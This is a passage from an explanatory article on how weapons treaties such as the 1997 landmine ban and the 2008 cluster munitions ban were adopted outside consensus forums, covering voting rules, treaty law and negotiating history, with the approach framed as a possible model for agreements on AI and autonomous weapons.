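# Weapons treaties made by majority vote or by willing states, and their use as a model for AI agreements

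## How weapons treaties are adopted and whom they bind

A multilateral weapons treaty is an agreement among many states to limit or ban a weapon. Governments have traditionally negotiated these treaties by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects. Since 1996, groups of states have bypassed that rule several times. Some organized their own conferences, which produced the bans on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Others went to the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a decision, and obtained treaties on nuclear testing (1996), the arms trade (2013) and nuclear weapons (2017). People who want rules for autonomous weapons, or for artificial intelligence in general, see these cases as a model because they expect at least one major power to refuse to agree.

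In Geneva, where most disarmament talks take place, one state can block a treaty that all the others want. The others can adopt the treaty in a forum that votes, but under the law of treaties it will not bind the state that objected, which limits the model. In November 2026 a Geneva conference considered whether to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) reports that a clear majority backed talks on a binding text, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and by the last morning "elaborate" had replaced it in the draft. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for legal rules on these weapons. With a vote, the majority would probably have got its negotiation, but Russia would still have been free to ignore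 any resulting treaty.

### From mandate to binding law

A treaty begins with a mandate, the decision to open talks. The mandate sets the subject, who may take part, how long the work will last and often how the negotiators will make decisions. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a typical proposal, which seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, made before the November 2026 conference. An expert group open to all parties would have met in Geneva for twenty-five days over three sessions in 2027 and delivered a draft protocol at the end. The experts' previous mandate required them to conduct their work and adopt their report by consensus (United Nations, 2025), so every participant had a veto from the outset. A state that opposes having a treaty at all does best to oppose the mandate, since without one it never has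 to argue about the content.

Delegates then negotiate a draft, putting disputed words in square brackets and trading changes. The decision rule affects the negotiation even if nobody calls a vote. Where the majority can vote, a lone objector knows it may lose, so it has reason to settle for a change in wording. Under consensus, a lone objector can block the text, so the majority has to make concessions to keep it from objecting. In Løvold's account of the November talks, the pro-treaty states made one concession after another through the final night.

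A conference or the General Assembly adopts a treaty when it fixes the text. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general law on adoption. Article 9(1) keeps the older rule that every state which took part in drawing up a text must consent to it. Article 9(2) makes an exception for international conferences, where two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text "unless by the same majority they shall decide to apply a different rule". Conferences therefore adopt treaties by vote by default, but two thirds of those states can choose to require consensus instead.

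UN conferences normally count only votes for and against as "present and voting", so abstentions reduce the number of votes a text needs to pass. Suppose that 120 states attend, 60 vote for a text, 30 vote against and 30 abstain. The text passes because 60 is two thirds of the 90 votes cast, although only half of the states attending voted for it. If the 30 opponents had stayed away, the result would have been 60 to 0. Under consensus, any one of them could have stopped the text by attending and objecting. A state that boycotts a conference therefore gives up its veto if the conference decides by consensus, and makes a two-thirds majority easier to reach if the conference decides by vote.

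Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state. Each government then decides for itself whether to sign and join, and even one that voted for the text has no obligation to do either. For most weapons treaties, signing signals an intention to join and carries only the duty, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state usually consents to be bound later, by ratifying the treaty after any approval its constitution requires. An American president, for example, needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. A state that never signed can normally join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

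A treaty becomes law for the states that have consented to it only when it enters into force, and those states then become states parties. Under Article 24 the negotiators may set any condition for entry into force, and if they set none, all the negotiating states must consent first. Weapons treaties commonly require a fixed number of ratifications. Shortly before the landmine ban opened for signature, *Towards Ottawa* (Naidoo and McMillin, 1997) reported that it would need forty. If a treaty needs ratification by particular named states, as the nuclear test ban does, any one of them can keep it from entering into force even after a majority has voted to adopt it.

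A vote can decide whether talks begin and whether a text exists. It can also protect the content, since the drafters need not cut provisions to satisfy the last objector. But it cannot increase the number of states that the text binds, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that the state must accept any duty expressly and in writing. Even a treaty that the Assembly adopted by 192 votes to 1 would not change the dissenting state's legal position without its consent.

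Despite Article 34, a treaty rule can slowly come to bind states outside the treaty. Article 38 allows this if the rule becomes customary international law, which forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. But on the usual view, a state that persistently objects while the custom is forming stays exempt, so a military power that foresees being bound can avoid it by objecting early and repeatedly.

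Consensus does not bind any state either, which its defenders sometimes overlook. Ebo and Prizeman, two officials of the UN disarmament office, note in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026) that a state may join consensus on a treaty's text and then decline to join the treaty. Consensus does improve the chance that the important states will consent later. Even a state that consents may later leave, because Article 54 allows a party to withdraw on the terms set out in the treaty.

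### The three main forums

The Conference on Disarmament (CD) is a standing negotiating body in Geneva with 65 members, including the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. According to UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the CD and its predecessors negotiated that treaty and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Rule 18 of the CD's rules of procedure requires consensus for the conduct of work and for all decisions, on procedure as well as substance. As the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* explains, a single member can therefore block the yearly programme of work, without which the formal business does not start. A majority cannot change the rule, because the CD must also adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, according to UNIDIR's *The Conference on Disarmament* (2023). About two thirds of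 the UN's members have no seat, though they may ask to take part as non-members.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose parties meet in Geneva and add protocols on particular weapons. Its five protocols so far cover blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, among other things. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) puts its membership at 128 countries. Its consensus rule rests more on practice than on text. Under Article 8 of the Convention, a conference may agree on new protocols "with the full participation of all States represented", and must adopt them in the same manner as the Convention itself. The word "consensus" appears neither in that clause nor in the rule on decisions in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), which simply refers back to Article 8. In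 the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), however, the president of the parties' 2001 conference stated that they had always proceeded by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote. A determined majority might try to argue from the wording of these texts that a vote is possible, but decades of its own conduct and mandates that now specify consensus would count against that argument.

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a simple majority for most questions and two thirds of the members present and voting for important ones, including recommendations on international peace and security. Disarmament proposals go first to the Assembly's First Committee, where voting is routine. According to Ebo and Prizeman, the committee voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at the eightieth session and held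 160 further votes on single paragraphs. Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, but the Assembly can use a resolution to adopt the text of a treaty and open it for signature, or to convene a conference that will write one. When it adopts a text itself, it follows its own voting rules, as Article 5 of the Vienna Convention allows.

In all of these places, consensus requires only that no state formally objects, so it is looser than unanimity. A state can let a text pass and put its complaints about parts of it on record. In July 2025, for instance, the United States joined consensus on a UN report about security in the use of information technology, and in the same session dissociated itself from four paragraphs over references to gender and to the UN's development goals.

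The argument for consensus is that it keeps the states whose restraint matters most in the negotiations. In the CCW's preamble, the parties said they wanted every state to join, "especially the militarily significant States", and a power that knows it cannot be outvoted has less to fear from attending. The argument is hard to reject for limits on the possession of nuclear weapons because, as Ebo and Prizeman observe, such measures need the consent of the states that have the weapons.

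The argument against consensus is that a state can use the same protection to block any result, or to weaken the text to what the least willing participant will accept. Consensus also hides how much opposition there is. Ebo and Prizeman point out that several states may share an objection and let one delegation voice it.

### Two ways round consensus, and two things that resemble them

States that give up on a consensus body can negotiate a treaty in a free-standing process, outside any standing UN body and under rules the participants set themselves. A small core group of governments issues the invitations, drafts a text and steers the meetings. Participants select themselves, usually by endorsing the aim in advance, so those who want the treaty dominate the conference that writes it. Naidoo and McMillin quoted the slogan of the landmine talks as "open to all, but hostage to no-one". After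 the landmine and cluster munition talks, UNIDIR commented that setting up a new forum for every treaty "is not a big deal", although avoiding the need to do so had been one argument for a permanent body like the CD.

The other way is through the General Assembly, which can adopt a finished text that a consensus body has failed to pass, as it did with the test ban, or call a conference where voting is possible, as it did for nuclear weapons. Every UN member may take part, whether or not it supports the project. The treaty therefore has a better claim to represent the whole membership, and opponents cannot complain that a group of like-minded states wrote it among themselves. But the sponsors need a majority of the votes cast and cannot choose who attends, and opponents may propose amendments and sometimes win them. A core group that starts its own process avoids these problems, but the most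 heavily armed states are more likely to be missing from its conference.

Both routes end in a treaty. States can instead make a political declaration, a written commitment that is not legally binding. It needs no ratification or entry into force and takes effect when governments endorse it. States sometimes adopt such a commitment after planning to negotiate a treaty. Ebo and Prizeman recall that the 2001 UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms was at first meant to negotiate a binding instrument but adopted a political programme by consensus. A state can disregard a declaration even more easily than a treaty. Russia, for example, distanced itself from a 2023 UN framework on the management of ammunition and later announced that it did not intend to comply with the framework's provisions, including those on reporting.

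A group led by a great power also avoids the need for consensus, and may look like a free-standing process. The Proliferation Security Initiative is the standard example. President George W. Bush launched it in May 2003 with ten other governments to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials at sea, in the air and on land. The participants agreed on a short statement of principles that September, and more than a hundred states have since endorsed it. The initiative has no treaty or secretariat, and participants act under their existing national and international legal powers. In the landmine and cluster munition processes, small and middle-sized states wrote binding law and hoped the great powers would follow. In this case, the state with the strongest navy founded the initiative and asked others to cooperate in operations it was willing to carry out itself. Where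 the United States wanted legal certainty about boarding suspect vessels, it negotiated bilateral agreements with Liberia, Panama and other countries whose flags many merchant ships fly.

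## The landmine ban: the Ottawa process, 1996–1997

The first free-standing process grew out of a disappointing review of the CCW. Protocol II of that convention regulates mines, and from September 1995 its parties tried to strengthen the rules on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. They closed the review on 3 May 1996 with limits instead of a ban. The amended protocol extended the rules to civil wars, outlawed anti-personnel mines that deminers cannot detect, and required those scattered from a distance to destroy or deactivate themselves, but armies could still use the rest. Maslen and Herby (1998) write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that more than forty states already supported a total ban. Both were in the delegation of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) at the later treaty talks, and the ICRC had campaigned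 for a ban. As the review ended, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of pro-ban states that autumn.

Fifty states came to Ottawa in October 1996 as full participants, including the United States, Britain and France. Another 24 sent observers, including Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, ended his closing speech by inviting every government to return before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty. Canada signalled by setting this deadline that the willing states would go ahead without the others. The invitation surprised the delegates because only about fifty governments had publicly backed a ban, and most diplomats thought the amended protocol was the strictest agreement achievable. *Commemorating the 20th Anniversary of the Negotiation, Adoption and Signing* (2017), a history by the treaty's secretariat, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention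 Implementation Support Unit, quotes Axworthy as later calling the invitation "a well thought out strategy".

A core group of states formed to meet the deadline. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *International Strategy Conference* page lists its members as Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Austria wrote the drafts, and other members hosted meetings and canvassed their regions.

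The process also gained support from General Assembly resolution 51/45 S, which the United States introduced. According to a United Nations (1996) press release, the American delegate acknowledged that some states had security concerns about borders or demilitarized zones. One paragraph of the resolution urged states to "pursue vigorously" a binding agreement to ban the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. That paragraph set no date and named no forum, so a government could vote for it and still oppose Canada's timetable.

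The official United Nations record gives the result of the vote on 10 December 1996 as 155 to none, with 10 abstentions. According to a note in the record, Bangladesh and Belgium later told the UN secretariat they had meant to vote in favour, which accounts for the figure of 157 in Maslen and Herby. The treaty secretariat's history gives 154. The United Nations listed the abstainers that day as Belarus, China, Cuba, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, Syria and Turkey. India voted in favour but later attended the treaty conference only as an observer.

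The Oslo attendance figures below come from Velin's *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997), a detailed report on the final conference for the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*. The other attendance figures come from Maslen and Herby.

| Date | Place | States present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 October 1996 | Ottawa | 50 participants, 24 observers | Canada's invitation to sign within 14 months |
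| 12–14 February 1997 | Vienna | 111 | Comments on Austria's first draft |
| 24–25 April 1997 | Bonn | 121 | No agreement on verification |
| 24–27 June 1997 | Brussels | 156 | 97 states signed a declaration sending Austria's third draft to Oslo |
| 1–18 September 1997 | Oslo | 90 participants, 32 observers | Adoption of the treaty |

Attendance overstates support, since many governments came only to watch. The number of states that signed the Brussels Declaration is a better measure. The organisers had set 45 endorsements as their threshold for credibility, according to a report in a United Nations document, and after two days they had more than 79.

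While these meetings went on, the United States and some of its allies pressed for landmine talks in the Conference on Disarmament (CD). The CD's members spent the spring and summer of 1997 blocking one another's proposals and never agreed to take up landmines. Sources close to the Canadian government told Velin that the government wanted this outcome, at least until the text of the ban was finished. The consensus rule that had kept the pro-ban states from getting their treaty in the CCW helped them in the CD by preventing a rival negotiation.

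### How the draft changed

Austria circulated its first draft in November 1996, a second on 14 March 1997 and a third in May. The definition of an anti-personnel mine caused some of the hardest arguments. Amended Protocol II defines it as a mine "primarily designed" to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The ICRC feared that a government would claim a mine had some other primary purpose and keep it, even though it plainly worked as an anti-personnel mine. The first draft kept the word "primarily". States at the Vienna meeting were about evenly divided, but more of the active states then came to agree with the ICRC, and Austria dropped the word from its second draft.

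The same draft made clear that anti-vehicle mines remained legal even when they carried an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine if someone tampers with it. The participants at Oslo agreed that the ban would also cover improvised devices that function as anti-personnel mines. Australia proposed exempting mines whose effects could be confined to combatants, but the proposal failed, partly because nobody believed such mines existed.

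The deadline for destroying stockpiles became longer with each draft. Austria first proposed one year, with a possible extra year. The second draft allowed three years, and the final text allows four. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998) names Poland, Brazil, Spain, Italy, Chile, Ecuador and Croatia among the states that wanted more time, and all seven eventually signed.

The first draft gave countries five years to clear mines already in the ground, with a possible two-year extension. Delegates at Vienna pointed out that the worst-affected countries might need decades and would be in breach through no fault of their own. Some wanted no deadline at all, but the ICRC argued that a duty to clear mines "as soon as possible" would remove the urgency. The treaty adopted the ICRC's solution. Each party has ten years to clear every mined area it controls and may request extensions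 of up to ten years at a time, which the other parties decide on by majority vote.

These changes gave governments more time to clean up, but the ban on laying new mines still applied from a party's first day in the treaty. The text is looser on mines kept for training deminers, allowing the "minimum number absolutely necessary" without giving a figure. Several delegations said at adoption that one or two thousand would be enough, and nobody objected. Within a year Norway had announced it would keep 50 and Hungary none, while Italy and Spain each planned to keep 10,000.

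Campaigners took part in the drafting from the beginning. Austria discussed its first draft with Canada, Switzerland and selected organisations at the Quakers' UN office in Geneva before sending it out. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which six non-governmental organisations had founded in 1992, circulated its own draft treaty in January 1997. The ICBL was officially an observer at Oslo, but Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands each had at least one campaigner in their delegations, and some of these campaigners negotiated the article on assistance as diplomats.

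That article requires every party "in a position to do so" to help care for and rehabilitate mine victims. The campaign got their social and economic reintegration added. It did not win all its demands, including one for a strict limit on mines kept for training.

The ICRC has to stay neutral, so it could not denounce particular governments as the ICBL did, but it had better access to armed forces. It commissioned a study of how armies had used anti-personnel mines over 55 years. Eight military officers concluded that the human cost far outweighed the mines' limited military value, and 55 other serving or retired officers from 19 countries endorsed the finding. This made a ban easier to justify in defence ministries, since a government that accepted the finding would be giving up little of military value. The argument had less force in Washington, where the military considered mines essential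 to the defence of South Korea.

Public attention to landmines peaked just as the final talks began. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had visited mine victims in Angola and Bosnia in 1997, died the day before the Oslo conference opened. Maslen and Herby count the media coverage that followed among the reasons for the conference's success. Nobody can measure how much the coverage contributed, but 97 states had already committed themselves to a ban by June.

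### Voting at Oslo

Norway announced draft rules of procedure at the end of the Brussels meeting, based on those governments had used to negotiate the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. If delegates could not reach consensus, they could decide by a two-thirds majority. Only states that had formally supported the Brussels Declaration could vote as participants. The declaration called for a comprehensive ban and for signature by the end of 1997, so a state had to accept that aim before it could vote on the treaty's wording. Other states could attend and speak as observers but could not vote. The participants adopted these rules by consensus on the first day of the Oslo conference, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*.

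The condition for entry to the Oslo conference probably mattered as much as the voting rule. Of the 156 states at Brussels, 97 signed the declaration. If all 156 could have voted at Oslo and the other 59 had opposed the ban, its supporters would have fallen seven votes short of two thirds. Many of the 59 would more likely have abstained, but the core group would have had to bargain with them. Instead it negotiated with states that had already accepted a ban in principle.

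The conference never held a vote, as Jacob Selebi, the South African ambassador who chaired it, confirmed to Velin. But because a vote was possible, a participant explained, Selebi and the delegates who helped him could conclude "this is where the majority of the views are" and move on, even if a delegation objected. The objector could insist on a vote, but had little reason to do so unless it had enough support to win. Delegates submitted at least 57 amendments, and the conference still finished within its three weeks.

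The African states were an obstacle to anyone who wanted to weaken the draft. They included some of the most heavily mined countries, such as Angola and Mozambique, and experts from 41 African states had met in South Africa that May to discuss landmines. Velin writes that they made up about a third of the participants and could keep any concession to the United States from getting the majority it needed. Her own list has 26 African states out of 90, which is slightly too few to do this alone if every state voted. A proposal would then have needed 60 votes, so the African group would have needed five allies to reach the 31 votes that could stop it, and the core group could easily supply them. If abstentions did not count, as is usual at UN conferences, the 26 could have blocked a proposal without allies once 13 other delegations abstained.

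Under the two-thirds rule, 31 opponents could also have defeated the treaty itself. There were fewer than 31 among the participants, because most governments that opposed a ban had no vote.

### The American demands

The United States announced on 18 August 1997 that it would participate fully in the Oslo conference. It had not done so at any earlier stage of the process, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. American demands shifted during the conference, but observers told Velin that the underlying position had not changed in a year and a half.

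The best-known American demand was an exception for Korea. Negotiators worded it generally, to cover activities in support of a United Nations command in any place where such a command had concluded an armistice. President Bill Clinton argued that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of one million, 27 miles from Seoul. He said that mines would slow an attack until reinforcements arrived, and that no civilians lived in the demilitarized zone where the mines were.

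Washington also wanted to keep a weapon that scatters anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines to make the anti-tank mines harder for enemy soldiers to remove. Since the treaty allowed anti-handling devices, the Americans proposed that an anti-personnel mine should count as an anti-handling device if it lay "near" an anti-tank mine. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Clinton complained that the treaty permitted other countries' anti-tank systems while banning the American one, and pointed out that the American mines destroyed or deactivated themselves after a battle. The other delegations still had a reason to treat the systems differently. An anti-handling device is meant to go off when somebody deliberately disturbs the mine, whereas a scattered anti-personnel mine can kill a person walking past.

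Celina Tuttle, a campaigner who attended the conference, wrote in Peace Magazine that the last American package combined these two exceptions with a nine-year deferral and a right to withdraw on 90 days' notice or in time of conflict. The right to withdraw during a conflict would have let a state resume using mines when it needed them.

Many delegates also argued, according to The Independent, that a concession to one state would lead to concessions to all. They had reason to worry. Venezuela wanted to reserve the right to use mines if its security and territory were seriously threatened, and Japan wanted to let states defer the ban. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the American requests. If the conference had made an exception for Korea, it would have found it hard to reject these governments' own cases.

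Two days before the talks were due to end, the participants gave the United States another 24 hours. In a telephone call, Clinton and Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, discussed dropping every US demand except the long deferral. The campaigners and the firmest pro-ban governments denounced the idea. The United States then withdrew, Velin writes, "rather than force a vote it knew it was going to lose". On 17 September the remaining participants agreed on the text in less than half an hour, and they formally adopted it the next day.

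Speaking informally, delegates gave another reason for refusing the Americans. They said Russia and China would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, so there was no point in weakening the text to satisfy the United States. Before the conference, Canada and several other governments had argued that American membership might eventually lead both countries to join.

The evidence supports the delegates' prediction. Russia and China had both abstained on the 1996 resolution, which only called for an agreement and contained no treaty text they could object to. China took no part in the process, and Russia only observed it. In its closing statement at Oslo, Russia described the treaty as an obstacle to a global ban and said it preferred to discuss mines in the CD. An exception for Korea would not have met either country's security concerns. Over the following months, Russian officials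 spoke of signing "in due time", but neither Russia nor China has joined. This record cannot prove how they would have reacted to a weaker treaty, but nothing suggests they were waiting for the United States.

A concession might still have been worthwhile even if the prediction was right. American membership had value of its own, because the United States held mines, deployed forces around the world and had military ties to many of the states that were about to sign. The deferral was the most promising basis for a compromise. It would have left the definition intact, and even without it, Clinton ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives to mines in Korea by 2006, the date the American negotiators had sought. A deferral could have made this target a legal duty if the Senate had approved the treaty.

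But any state, including those still laying mines, could have used the general transition period that the conference discussed. Maslen and Herby also report that the United States did not think the version on offer was enough to ensure that it would join early, and that the participants then dropped the idea. So the participants did not turn down a firm offer of American membership in return for one modest change. The risk of further exceptions was a better reason for refusing the United States than the likely behaviour of Russia and China.

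### Verification

The treaty relies mainly on states to report on themselves. Each party must report to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days, and then every year, on its stockpiles, its mined areas and the mines it has destroyed. No international inspectorate checks these reports.

If one party suspects another of a violation, it can send a request for clarification through the Secretary-General, and the other has 28 days to reply. An unsatisfied party can take the matter to the next meeting of the parties, or propose a special meeting, which takes place if at least a third of the parties agree within 14 days. A majority of those voting can then send a fact-finding mission on 72 hours' notice. The mission may stay for up to 14 days, but no more than seven at any one site. After its report, the parties may ask the state to correct the problem and may suggest further steps, by a two-thirds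 vote if consensus fails, but they cannot impose a penalty.

This was a compromise between two camps, one led by Germany and the other by Mexico. Germany wanted something closer to real verification than self-reporting. It had hosted the Bonn meeting, which dealt only with this question, and had written an options paper for it. Mexico at first opposed any verification. It argued that the treaty belonged to humanitarian law, which traditionally bans a weapon without setting up inspections, and that inspections would not work in practice. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland also thought detailed verification unnecessary and feared it would deter some states from joining. The ICRC favoured independent investigations of reported mine use, but urged governments not to delay the ban over the issue. It cited the 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas warfare, which most states had respected although it had no verification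 system.

The final text made fact-finding missions compulsory, as Germany wanted, but satisfied Mexico by preventing any single accuser from setting off the procedure. The drafters also softened the language by calling a state under suspicion the "requested" state instead of the "inspected" one, and by sending it a "mission" instead of a team of experts.

A senior source complained to Velin that the details on definition and verification had "cut the line to Russia, China and India", and called the treaty a bad precedent "because it's a loose system". The complaint has some logic, since a state that expects to fight a neighbour takes a risk if it destroys its mines and cannot confirm that the neighbour has done the same. Verification did matter to some undecided governments, including Australia and Japan, which both welcomed the improvements they had won in this part of the text.

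However, the lack of inspections is a weak explanation for why the large holders stayed away. Velin's summary of Russia's closing statement mentions the exclusion of Russia's security interests, an alleged conflict with amended Protocol II and the choice of forum, but not a lack of inspections. Russia and China had also abstained in 1996, before anyone had negotiated a compliance system.

Stricter inspections would have been hard to design anyway. A diplomat who was not at Oslo told Velin that the treaty did too little to establish who was using mines, and too much about activities no one could track. A small workshop can make anti-personnel mines, and they are easy to smuggle and hide. An inspectorate modelled on the one for chemical weapons would have cost far more and might still have missed a hidden stockpile.

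### Signature and entry into force

After the American withdrawal, Tuttle expected five other participants not to sign: Australia, Japan, Kuwait, Poland and Venezuela. All but Kuwait signed in Ottawa that December, and Kuwait acceded in 2007. Spain, which had suggested at Oslo that it was not ready, and Greece, which had been only an observer, also signed. The conference lost the United States by refusing exceptions, but it kept nearly all the hesitant governments that had wanted a softer text. Poland, however, did not ratify until 2012 and has since left the treaty.

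Accounts of the signing ceremony give either 121 or 122 signatories. The United Nations' *Convention sur l'interdiction de l'emploi, du stockage, de la production*, the official treaty record, lists 121 signatures on 3 and 4 December 1997. Kenya signed on 5 December, the day after the ceremony ended, which probably explains the higher number.

The treaty allows no reservations, so a state cannot join and exempt itself from a provision. Some American allies nevertheless attached statements on how they would keep working with the United States. The treaty forbids parties to assist anyone in a banned activity, but Canada and Australia declared that their forces would not break this rule merely by taking part in joint operations with a mine-using state outside the treaty.

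The number of ratifications needed to bring the treaty into force was another compromise. Some governments thought Austria's figure of forty was too high, while others wanted a higher one because they would be giving up mines before their neighbours did. The ICRC pointed out that the 1949 Geneva Conventions had needed only two. The conference kept forty. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified on the day they signed. The fortieth state consented on 16 September 1998, just under a year after the adoption at Oslo, and the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999.

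## The cluster munitions ban: the Oslo process, 2007–2008

Ten years after the landmine ban, a second free-standing process began, this time to ban cluster munitions. A cluster munition is a container, dropped from an aircraft or fired from the ground or a ship, that opens and scatters explosive submunitions over a wide area. Armies use it against spread-out targets such as troops, vehicles and airfields. Soldiers cannot aim the submunitions individually, so an attack near a town can hit homes as well as military targets. Some submunitions also fail to explode and lie on the ground for years, where a farmer or a child can set them off. Many governments that held the weapon said better fuzes would solve the problem of unexploded submunitions, and much of the negotiation was about whether they were right.

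The CCW already had a protocol on clearing explosive remnants of war, but it did not ban any cluster munitions. The CCW's parties held a review conference in November 2006, three months after the war in southern Lebanon had left large numbers of unexploded submunitions. Grip describes the conference in *Limiting conventional arms for humanitarian reasons*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The parties could not agree on it and settled for a meeting of experts on how existing law applied. On the last day, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a separate conference in Oslo. Norway invited only countries "prepared to develop a new legally binding international instrument" and openly proposed in its letter to work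 outside the CCW.

### Who could negotiate

At the Oslo conference in February 2007, 46 of the 49 states present promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Their declaration called for a ban on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" but did not specify which ones, so France, Germany and Britain could endorse it while still hoping to keep some of their stocks. The core group was Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru.

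Much of what follows comes from *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008), a detailed account by a former New Zealand diplomat working at UNIDIR. The attendance figures for the first three meetings also come from this account. The Wellington figure is from *From Welly to Dublin* (Disarmament Insight, 2008), and the Dublin figures are from the United Nations copy of the conference's final document.

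| Date | Place | States present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–23 February 2007 | Oslo | 49 | 46 states promised a treaty by the end of 2008 |
| 23–25 May 2007 | Lima | 68 | More developing and affected countries joined the talks |
| 5–7 December 2007 | Vienna | 138 | Agreement on the less disputed exclusions |
| 18–22 February 2008 | Wellington | 122 | A declaration sent the core group's draft to Dublin |
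| 19–30 May 2008 | Dublin | 107 participants, 20 observers | Adoption of the treaty |

Before the Vienna conference, the core group rewrote the definition of a cluster munition. Its *Vienna Discussion Text* (2007) dropped the words about unacceptable harm and included any munition designed to release explosive submunitions, with three lines left blank for exclusions. A government that wanted to keep a weapon now had to show why it should be excluded.

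Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland argued for exempting accurate and reliable models. The obvious candidate was the M85, a submunition with a self-destruct device. Several of the governments seeking exemptions held it. Norwegian researchers and a British bomb-disposal expert presented a study of the M85 at Vienna. They used government test data and surveys from southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired it in 2006, and concluded that the self-destruct device did not make the weapon acceptable. According to Borrie, the study made a strong impression. By the end of the meeting, delegates had filled two of the three lines with uncontroversial items such as smoke and flares, and had left the third for everything still in dispute.

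The disagreement became bitter at Wellington. A loose group that called itself "like-minded", mostly military allies of the United States, wanted to amend the draft there. A larger group, including Indonesia, Lebanon and Costa Rica, wanted no exemptions, and the core group nicknamed its members the "teetotallers". Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired the meeting, refused to open the draft to amendment and put the allies' proposals in a separate compendium. Under the Dublin rules, the core group's draft was the "basic proposal" and the contents of the compendium were only other proposals.

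As in the landmine talks, only states that had endorsed a declaration, in this case the one from Wellington, could vote at the final conference. Seventy-two states endorsed it at the Wellington meeting. Scoop's *Next Stage of Negotiations to Ban Cluster Bombs* reports 106 shortly before the Dublin conference, and Borrie counts 119 by the end of the conference's first week. The Wellington Declaration screened states less strictly than its Brussels model because it repeated the phrase about unacceptable harm, so governments that wanted wide exemptions could endorse it in good faith and keep arguing for them at the conference.

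The US allies could not expect to win a vote. The Dublin rules asked delegates to seek general agreement first and allowed a two-thirds majority to decide if that failed. If all 107 participants had voted, 36 could have blocked a proposal, but only ten of the allies signed the group's joint paper on definitions. Thirty-four of the participants were African, and 40 African states had backed a strong treaty at a meeting in Zambia that April. The allies' bargaining power came from their weapons and the possibility that they would refuse to join.

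The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan did not attend the Dublin conference. At the 1997 landmine negotiations, the United States had presented its demands directly and left when it could not get them accepted. This time it privately pressed its allies, who used the negotiations to raise its concerns about joint military operations.

### Article 2: which munitions stay legal

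MacKay took charge of the definition at Dublin. He held open consultations in which campaigners and the ICRC could question each claim, and often asked an explosives expert for a technical opinion. His first compromise exempted munitions that passed four tests. Norway, with support from France and the campaigners, wanted a test of weight as well, and the conference added one in the second week. Under Article 2 a munition escapes the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

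- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each submunition can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it inoperable when a component such as a battery runs out.

The first three tests limit the area that the weapon covers, and the last two reduce the danger from submunitions that fail. A munition must pass all five, so one that scatters hundreds of bomblets is banned even if it has a good fuze. The definition also leaves out munitions designed only for air defence and those with submunitions of twenty kilograms or more.

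The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS are artillery shells whose submunitions use sensors to find individual vehicles. Both met all five tests, but most of the allies' other stocks did not. During the first week, France announced that it was withdrawing its M26 rocket, which made up more than 90 per cent of its cluster munitions. Britain fought to keep a rocket for its Apache helicopters until the night of 27 May, when *The Guardian* reported that the government would scrap all its cluster munitions. The prime minister, Gordon Brown, confirmed this the next day. The allies also failed to win a transition period during which they could keep using banned types.

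American officials later cited the two European shells as proof that the treaty did not ban all cluster munitions. That is correct if the term covers everything that scatters explosive submunitions. Two US senators, Jon Kyl and Richard Lugar, called the treaty's criteria arbitrary and preferred a one per cent limit on the failure rate. Any such threshold is partly arbitrary, and the choice of one that spared weapons belonging to governments at the negotiations was almost certainly deliberate. But an inspector can count and weigh submunitions, whereas a failure rate depends on the test conditions. The M85's failure rate in war had already differed greatly from its rate in laboratory tests.

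### Article 21: fighting alongside states outside the treaty

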